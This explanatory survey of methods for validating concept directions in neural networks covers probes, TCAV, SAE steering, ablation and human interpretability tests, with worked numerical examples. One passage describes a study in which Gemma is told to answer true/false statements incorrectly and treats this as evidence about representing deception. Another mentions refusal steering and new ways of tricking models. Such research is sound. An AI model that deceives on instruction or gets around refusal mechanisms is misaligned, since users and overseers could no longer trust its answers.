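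### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a direction entangled with a second concept if every example of the second concept scores higher along that direction than every example without the second concept. Real data rarely meet this condition, so they compared directions by cosine similarity instead.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity rose slightly. In the third, all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles, and the two directions were nearly as similar as directions found for the same concept in repeated runs. In the second version, "red" also had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't mention colour.

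The direction for "red" also pointed away from those for "blue" and "green". Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned that a shape can have only one colour, so that its "red" includes "not blue" and "not green". But the choice of negatives alone may explain this. Suppose a network has a separate activation for each of three colours. Red pictures average (1, 0, 0) and random pictures average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the direction for red, which is the difference between them, is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The red and blue directions found this way have a cosine similarity of −0.5, although the network represents the colours independently. With K equally common colours the similarity is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours.

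### Concepts tied to a position

An image network's activations usually form a grid, with many numbers for each location in the picture. A standard probe gives every number at every location its own weight, so it can learn "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call a direction spatially dependent if examples with the concept in one place always score higher along it than examples with the concept in another. To check for this, they map the direction's spatial norm, which is the length of the vector of weights at each location.

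The maps for individual stripe directions were uneven and differed from run to run, but the average over 30 runs was nearly uniform. When the example pictures had stripes on only one side, the maps were uneven in the same way.

Directions that depend on position can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and tested it with separate directions for stripes on the left and on the right. The left direction had a high TCAV score, while the right direction's score often didn't differ from those of random directions. The network responded to stripes differently depending on where they were, which a single stripe direction would not have shown. When position doesn't matter to the question, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend forcing the probe to use the same weights at every location, which generally gave directions closer to the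 intended concept.

### A melanoma classifier with plausible results

To show how useful these checks are in practice, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Its AUROC was 0.91. They tested 12 medical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three things that shouldn't matter: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. For each concept, they used 70 example pictures and trained 30 directions with different negative examples.

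The probes for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as negatives, even though the TCAV scores looked reassuring. Irregular features, which doctors associate with cancer, tended to have high scores for the malignant class, and many scores agreed across layers. Replacing the random pictures with pictures labelled as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar directions. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures".

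This would be expected if both directions mostly represented "has visible vascular structures", because both sets of positives have them and the shared negatives don't. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical directions gives meaningful TCAV scores. Using irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones, which makes the concept relative, would remove the shared part, but the probe would still need to be accurate.

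The probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate. The spatial norms for dark borders were high only at the top of the picture, which suggested that the examples were lopsided. Flipping the example pictures at random improved accuracy and gave significant scores in more layers, but the results were still inconclusive. The ruler concept had a positive influence on the "malignant" prediction in one layer and a negative influence in another, even though the probes for those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence that the network used dark corners.

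Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, plotting spatial norms, and checking that related concepts are related as expected. They also warn that a positive TCAV score may come from a different, entangled concept. In the melanoma case, the scores agreed with medical knowledge even though the directions probably didn't represent the concepts, so such agreement is not enough to validate a direction.

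### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they ask whether a questionnaire measures anxiety or something that accompanies it, such as tiredness. They say a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains that Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced the term in 1955, treated a construct as part of a network of testable relations with other constructs and with observations. Checking for the expected relation between regular and irregular vascular structures is one test of this kind.

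*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to measures built from language models' representations. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with related concepts, and discriminant validity if it remains distinct from nuisance attributes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, defines discriminant validity more precisely. Two concepts may be correlated, but when the first is held fixed, its score shouldn't vary with the second.

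Accuracy can't establish this. Let the target concept T and the nuisance attribute N each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

The score s₂ is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α < 1 when T = 0. Both scores therefore rank every positive above every negative and have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes and T doesn't. The grass direction is an example of this, with stripes as the nuisance and α = 0.8.

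### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein measured the problem by editing texts to change the nuisance but not the target. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Typical edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the review to change the opinion of the food | 41% of 210 |
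| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Swap pronouns, gendered nouns and first name | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative review | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 58% of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative review | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 68% of 1,083 |

Klein used two small open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each setting, Klein built 70 standard probes from seven layers, using differences of averages, logistic regression and a related regression method. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. For example, most surgeons were men and most nurses were women, close to the real proportions in the biographies.

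Klein's main measure, here called the nuisance shift, is

(average change in the probe's score after a nuisance-only edit) / (average gap between the scores of the two target classes).

The shift is positive if the score moves towards the class that the nuisance accompanied in training. A shift of 0 means the score has no net dependence on the nuisance, and a shift of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. For the score s₂ above, the shift is α.

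The table compares probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The last three columns give the average shift of the probe each method chose.

| Setting | Model | Nuisance shift of equally accurate probes | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by exceptions | By exceptions, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | Qwen | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
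| | Gemma | 0.25–0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | Qwen | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.11–0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | Qwen | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | Qwen | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma | 0.06–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 standard probes were equally accurate. Swapping the gender cues moved the occupation score of one of these probes by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and that of another by 42%. On the restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion of the food moved some probes' "service" scores most of the way to the other class. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely moved the scores.

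Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with a smaller shift. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence didn't help to choose between probes either, because on the restaurant reviews all the most accurate probes responded fully to changes in the opinion of the service.

In the Amazon reviews, the dependence came from a connection that existed only in the probes' training examples. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while first-person wording is about equally common in both. But when Klein made each match the sentiment in 90% of the training texts, the typical shift was 0.12–0.17 for first person and only 0.05–0.06 for negation.

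Some of these numbers are less certain than others, because the two judges often disagreed and two other language models rated 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. The size of the shift on the restaurant reviews also depends on which edits one accepts, though the ranking of the probes barely changes. Each experiment covers only the nuisance attributes that Klein named, so a probe with a small shift may still depend on something else.

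### Remedies and what they cost

The most effective remedy is to balance the training examples so that the nuisance is unrelated to the target. With balanced examples, the net shift of the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews.

When balanced examples aren't available, Klein suggests choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on the exceptions, such as male nurses and female surgeons. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Choosing the probe this way reduced the shift wherever the usual choice had a substantial one, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. This stress test doesn't prove that a probe is valid, because a probe that detected only gender, with the sign reversed, would also rank all the exceptions correctly.

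The larger reductions came from probes that Klein trained after removing the direction associated with the nuisance. With these among the candidates, choosing by exceptions reduced the shift in every setting and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. AUROC fell more, by about 0.035, in a supplementary test on toxic comments. The most accurate standard probes in that test usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group, so the reduced shift still looks worth the loss in AUROC.

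Another approach is to make the directions for different concepts perpendicular. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties have similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. They trained the directions for 40 attributes together, with a penalty for every pair that wasn't perpendicular:

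total loss = loss for fitting the concepts + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is a concept direction, I is the identity matrix and α here sets the strength of the penalty. The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and the average AUROC fell only slightly, though some concepts lost more, with "young" losing the most.

Erogullari and colleagues also trained a network on pictures in which a timestamp often accompanied blond hair and a white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations made the network much less accurate on clean pictures. After they made the directions perpendicular to each other, removing the timestamp direction lowered that accuracy only a little.

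Perpendicular directions can still be wrong. In the grass example, the difference of averages gives (1, 0.8) for stripes and (0.8, 1) for grass. Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are correct. But keeping the stripe direction and turning only the grass direction gives (−0.62, 0.78) for grass. The derivative for grass is then −1.25, so grass appears to count against "zebra".

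### When entanglement is a finding

Entanglement can be a measurement error caused by the researcher's examples or method, or it can reflect a real connection between the concepts in the network. The simplest way to tell which is to change the examples. First-person wording stopped affecting the sentiment score once the training texts were balanced, so it would have been wrong to report it as part of the model's concept of sentiment.

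In the restaurant reviews, by contrast, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, even with balanced examples. If the two concepts move the activations equally far, changing the food opinion shifts a service score based on the difference of averages by 0.65 to 0.83 times as much as changing the service opinion does. Both directions probably include something like "positive review". This overlap is worth reporting, and "service sentiment" would be a misleading name for such a direction. Some equally accurate probes were much less affected by food, so the activations also contain a more specific signal for service. Measures such as purity or interference, which test how much information a subspace contains about a second concept, can help show how far the two concepts overlap.

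The high TCAV score of "red" for striped triangles is harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues consider it misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network can recognise striped triangles without red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake, because every red shape in that version of Elements was a triangle. The example pictures for "red" also contained only triangles, so the direction would have included "triangle" whatever the network had learned.

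An image with red striped squares and no triangles would help settle the question. If adding red to the squares raises the score for "striped triangles", the network has learned to treat red as evidence, and the entanglement is in the model. If the score doesn't change, the high TCAV score probably came from the examples.

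## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the concept

The test with red squares changes the network's input. A researcher can also change the activations directly and observe the output. This intervention can show whether the output depends on the information that a probe finds, which the probe's accuracy can't show.

### How a concept can be decodable but unused

The zebra example in the first section showed that activations can contain a concept without the output responding to it. This can happen in real networks because information that one layer uses may remain in later layers that don't use it.

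Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied this in a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and computes a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. A summary token collects information about the whole picture, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it learned to do perfectly. They then trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. To test which tokens affected the answer, they ran the network on two pictures and copied a token's activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching.

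| Token | Layers | Can a probe predict the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

The result for object tokens in the final layers partly follows from the network's design. After the tokens last exchange information, nothing in an object token can affect the answer, even if a probe can find a lot of information there.

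The middle layers showed the opposite, more surprising mismatch. Huang and Chang took an object that appeared in both a two-object picture and a one-object picture. Copying its token from the first picture into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely predict the count from such tokens. One possible reason is that the probe had to give the exact count, while a rough signal such as "more than one" might be enough to change a 1 to a 2. In a test with three objects, copying one object's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which fits this explanation. The experiments covered one network and 20 pairs of pictures.

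### Three interventions and two checks

A researcher can remove a concept (ablation), replace its value with the value from another input (a swap), or add more of it (steering). The table shows each intervention on the zebra photograph from the first section, which has activations h = (3, 1) and a stripe value of 2.6 along the stripe direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The swap uses the stripe value of the brown cow, which has activations h′ = (1, 0.5).

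| Intervention | New activations | Result for the zebra | New stripe value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (v · h)v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Swap | h + (v · h′ − v · h)v | (2.04, −0.28) | 1.0 |
| Steering, with α = 2 | h + αv | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |

The rest of the network then runs on the new activations, and the researcher compares the output with the original. The network doesn't necessarily compute a stripe value of 0 for an animal without stripes, since the cow's value is 1.0, so some researchers replace the value with its average over a dataset. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers subtract its activation multiplied by its dictionary direction.

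Any large enough change to the activations can alter the output, so the first check is to repeat the intervention with random directions or features. These should match the ones being tested in anything else that could explain the effect, such as the number of directions removed, the size of the change, or how often the features are active.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" in four language models. They subtracted the direction for France from the activations for "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and counted the edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of these edits succeeded, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. A stricter control would add the direction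 for a third country, because a random direction is unlikely to favour any country.

The same experiments show that good decoding doesn't guarantee successful steering. For categories of organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent category 80% of the time, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. The low success rate in Qwen doesn't prove that the model doesn't use these categories, because a different direction or strength might have worked better.

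The second check is whether the output is still coherent. If steering turns a model's answer into gibberish, we learn little about the concept from the change. For free text, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. For fixed answers such as "True" and "False", they can count how many responses are still valid.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept from the model's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and removed the probe's directions from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what remained and removed its directions too, repeating this until a probe did at most one percentage point better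 than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations.

In the table, BERT's original accuracy at predicting words was about 94%. The random control removed the same number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
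|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes easily detected where phrases start and end, but removing that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5.

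The first row has to be read against the random control. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82, because both removals destroyed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions. The 87-point drop alone is therefore not strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its last step. If BERT lost only that property, its accuracy should recover. Accuracy recovered for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other useful information.

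They report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance. But they compared only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each, so this is weak evidence about how the two are related in general. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence, since they show directly that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

That result applies only to the final layer, and only when BERT can see the word it has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers also had an effect. A claim that a model doesn't use a concept should therefore specify the layer and the task.

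An average can also obscure which outputs depend on a concept. When the word was hidden, removing the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" from 78% to 4%, but reduced accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about the individual features that make up a probe's direction. Their probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to label factual statements "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly.

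Each of the 16,384 features in the SAE they used has a direction dᵢ and an activation zᵢ. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

alignment with the probe = |w · dᵢ|

sensitivity of the output = average of |∂M/∂zᵢ|,

where w is the probe's direction and M is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This 12% overlap is well above the 0.6 features expected by chance, but it means that most of the features aligned with the probe weren't among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

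They then ablated groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared features did.

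The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in some other tests. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The next table compares ablations on the same statements, averaged over five runs, except for the second row, which comes from a separate set of runs.

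| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The title *Decodability is Not Causality* makes the probe sound less relevant than it was, since removing the probe's whole direction flipped more answers than removing the shared features. Picking features by alignment alone was a mistake because it ignores how active they are. For example, a hypothetical feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.01 would add only 0.009 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5 would add 1. Taking activation into account, as in the second row, nearly tripled the number of flips. Gradients weren't a reliable guide either, since the 16 features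 with the highest average gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers.

Every answer remained either "True" or "False" after the ablations. This is a lenient test of coherence, because a model that always answered "True" would pass it. The original model came fairly close to that, answering "True" to 710 of 800 statements despite being told to answer incorrectly. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those 710 answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The counts differ much more than the rates because most of the original answers were "True". The experiment gives much weaker evidence about how the model represents deception than about what affects its choice between two words.

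### Features that detect and features that control

A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the text without making the model write about that concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls features that respond to a concept "input features" and features that promote it "output features".

To measure the difference, they first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction would favour most if the model converted it straight into a prediction. This technique is called the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they steered with the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated the increase in

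(1 − r/V) × p,

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

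Arad and colleagues sampled thousands of features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Features in these middle layers may still be useful, because both scores depend on a list of individual words, and a feature for something more abstract may have no such list.

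The distinction helps explain why SAE features often steer poorly. Researchers usually choose features by the texts that activate them, which favours input features. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues instead chose features with high output scores, and the SAE scored 0.55 at one layer. The benchmark's creators had published a score of 0.19 for that layer, but the SAE scored 0.29 when Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without selecting features. Selection therefore slightly less than doubled the score there, though they describe the overall improvement as two- to threefold. At the other layer they tested, selection raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

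*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer it. A researcher who wants to change an output should therefore test how a feature affects that output before choosing the feature.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

A feature that changes its target may also change other things. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tests this with generated sentences labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 382,000 sentences.

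They first measured how the concepts were spread over the features, without intervening. To calculate disentanglement, they trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the features and estimated how important each feature was for each concept. If Rᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ.

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature scores 1 if it matters for only one concept, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. Completeness uses the same formula with the roles of features and concepts reversed. It is 1 if a single feature carries all the importance for a concept, and close to 0 if the importance is spread evenly over many features.

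Most of the SAEs' features predicted only one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was split across several features (low completeness). Probes generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible. These scores suggest that steering with one feature might be too weak to change its concept fully, but shouldn't affect other concepts.

For the steering test, the researchers took the feature that correlated most with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every value. The log-odds of a value with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The selectivity of a feature is

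selectivity = |change in the target value| / (sum of |changes| in all values of the other three concepts).

Steering raised the target values but often changed unrelated concepts as well. For a standard SAE on Pythia-70M, trained on data with little correlation between concepts, average selectivity was 0.29. At that level, a feature that changes its target by 2.9 changes the other concepts by a total of 10. The denominator leaves out the target, so the score can exceed 1 and isn't a percentage. The target's share of the total change in this example is 2.9/12.9, or about 22%.

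The side effects are substantial, but the formula makes them look larger than they are for any single value because it adds up the changes in seven to nine other values, depending on the target. With a selectivity of 0.29, the target still changes about two to two and a half times as much as the average unrelated value. Selectivity also depends on the type of SAE. On the same model and data, an SAE that keeps only the most active features for each input averaged 0.84, the highest average in a range that started at 0.25 across all the settings.

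These side effects do not appear to come from interactions between features. When the researchers steered with two features at once, the result almost perfectly matched the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

Two features can have additive effects and still be poorly selective. Suppose feature A raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while feature B raises positive sentiment by 0.5 and past tense by 3. If their effects add, using both raises positive sentiment by 2.5 and past tense by 4. The features don't interact, but each changes both concepts. To be selective, A would have to change only sentiment and B only tense.

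Additivity could help correct side effects. In the example, adding A and subtracting a third of B would raise sentiment by about 1.83 and leave tense unchanged. But the experiment only added features, so it didn't test whether subtraction works as well. It also measured effects with probes, and the changes in the model's text might differ.

### One feature, different effects in different contexts

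Steering with a fixed direction also assumes that a feature does roughly the same thing in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is rarely true of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers removed the same feature in many contexts and, each time, recorded the changes in the logits of all possible next tokens as a vector. If the feature has a consistent effect, the average cosine similarity between these vectors is close to 1.

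They studied features for tasks that relied on facts from training, such as which country a city is in, and for tasks that relied on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence or applying a rule about made-up words. A feature for copying may do the same job in every prompt, but its effect on the logits would vary because it needs to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

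The features for prompt-based tasks were important as a group. In a task where certain words in the prompt determined the answer, removing nine features from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But only three of the 239 features selected for these tasks across three SAEs had a single consistent effect direction. Of the 10,632 features for facts about cities with enough data, 25 had one. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of the factual features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

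Hoang and colleagues conclude that even a feature with a clear meaning and a real effect on the output may not give a reliable direction for steering. Their evidence is good on consistency but weaker on the importance of individual features, because the ablations removed whole groups. Many features also received no clear classification, including 159 of the 239 for prompt-based tasks. The experiments removed features, so they don't directly show what adding a feature at high strength would do.

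These results are compatible with the additive effects above. Tests of additivity compare the separate effects of two features with their combined effect on the same inputs, whereas tests of consistency compare one feature's effects on different inputs. A feature's effects could be additive with those of other features in each sentence, even if the feature promoted a different word every time.

### Activations that never occur naturally

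An intervention can create activations that no real input would produce. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, but it does not affect the output. The second is always 0 on real pictures, but increasing it would raise the output. The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates striped pictures from plain ones perfectly. If we replace the value along this direction in a plain picture, (0, 0), with the value from a striped one, (1, 0), the plain picture's activations become (0.5, 0.5). The output rises because the second activation has increased, which never happens on real pictures, so the swap wrongly suggests that the network uses stripes.

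*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions produce unnatural activations. Some are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute, while others trigger hidden pathways like the one in the example. The paper reduces the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training an intervention, but only tests this in simple settings. Measuring how far the activations have moved isn't enough to identify the harmful cases because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, harmless changes also affect this measure.

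A researcher can still reduce the risk by making small changes, keeping each concept's value within the range seen on real inputs, and checking whether editing the input has the same effect. In the example, adding stripes to the plain picture itself would leave the output unchanged, which would expose the mistake.

Even without this problem, a successful intervention supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of making a language model refuse harmful requests. If changing the activations increases refusals, the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't show that it acts on the model's only refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model.

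### Backup copies

Ablation can also miss a concept that the model uses. In the gender example from the section on separability, two activations carried the same information, so removing one left the other intact. A network may also compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused another to have a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

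Elazar and colleagues observed something similar with concepts. They removed information about a word's part of speech, in 12 categories, from one of BERT's first seven layers, while leaving the word visible in the input. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The method removed only information that a linear probe could find, so later layers may have rebuilt the concept from what was left.

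A failed ablation is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a concept, a researcher should train new probes on the later layers to see whether the concept has returned, and try removing it from several layers at once. Swapping in a different value can also help, because it doesn't leave a gap for other components to fill. But if the rest of the network still holds the original value, a swap at one layer may fail for the same reason as an ablation.

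### The effect depends on the strength

With Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature, weak steering had no effect, moderate steering produced fluent sentences about hair, and strong steering made the model repeat "hair" over and over. Testing only at low strength would have missed the feature's effect, and testing only at high strength would have shown mostly damaged output.

The result of an ablation also depends on its strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that setting a component to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount for each prompt, because its original value varies. The number of components removed matters too. Tiwari and colleagues flipped more answers as they removed more shared features, up to 31% with 96 features. Removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the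 effect.

It is better to test a range of intervention strengths and plot the target effect, the side effects and the coherence of the output at each one, alongside random controls of the same size. The evidence for a concept is strongest when its effect appears at strengths that leave the output coherent and clearly exceeds the effect of the controls. The final measurement should use inputs that were not used to choose the layer or the strength.

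## Testing whether people can understand the concept

The last of the three tests is human interpretability. "Interpretable" can mean at least four things here, and each needs its own test.

| What "interpretable" can mean | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The examples look alike | People pick the odd one out |
| People agree on a name | Several people name the concept independently |
| The name predicts when the feature is active | People use the name to sort new inputs |
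| The concept helps people predict the model | People guess the model's output on new inputs |

A concept can pass some of these tests and fail others. People may see that a set of pictures belongs together without being able to name what the pictures share, or they may all agree on a name that is wrong.

### Spotting the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues used the odd-one-out test on ACE's image concepts, and their participants were right 99% of the time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to text, using SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each question showed four snippets that activated a feature and one intruder that didn't. Highlighting marked the activating words in the four snippets and random words in the intruder.

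Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves and averaged 65% over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The four snippets in each question activated the feature about equally strongly, so the researchers could test weak activations as well as strong ones. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weak ones. People who don't study SAEs might do worse, since they are less familiar with the kinds of features to expect.

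Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85, though it usually scored lower than people did. Measures that take less compute need to be used more cautiously. Li and colleagues approximate readability by measuring how coherent a concept's most activating patterns are. When Paulo and Belrose used a small text-comparison model to measure how similar a feature's examples were, the results correlated with human scores at only 0.48.

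The test's difficulty depends on the intruder. Ocean is easy to tell from fur, but one part of a zebra may be harder to tell from another. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues gave 41 people a harder version. Each question showed a picture with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, and participants had to match the region to its concept. For concepts found by ACE, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 99% in the original ACE study. The similar alternatives probably explain much of the drop, although the two studies also used different networks and pictures.

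### Agreeing on a name

Participants in the matching study also marked which concepts they recognised and described each of those in one or two words. The researchers converted the descriptions into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and compared them by cosine similarity. If people agree on names, descriptions of a concept should be similar to each other but not to descriptions of other concepts.

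The study compared ACE with MCD, which represents each concept as a subspace, and with HU-MCD, the researchers' own version of MCD. HU-MCD first uses a segmentation model to cut pictures along the outlines of objects.

| Method | Matched correctly | Recognised | Name similarity, same concept | Name similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
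| MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

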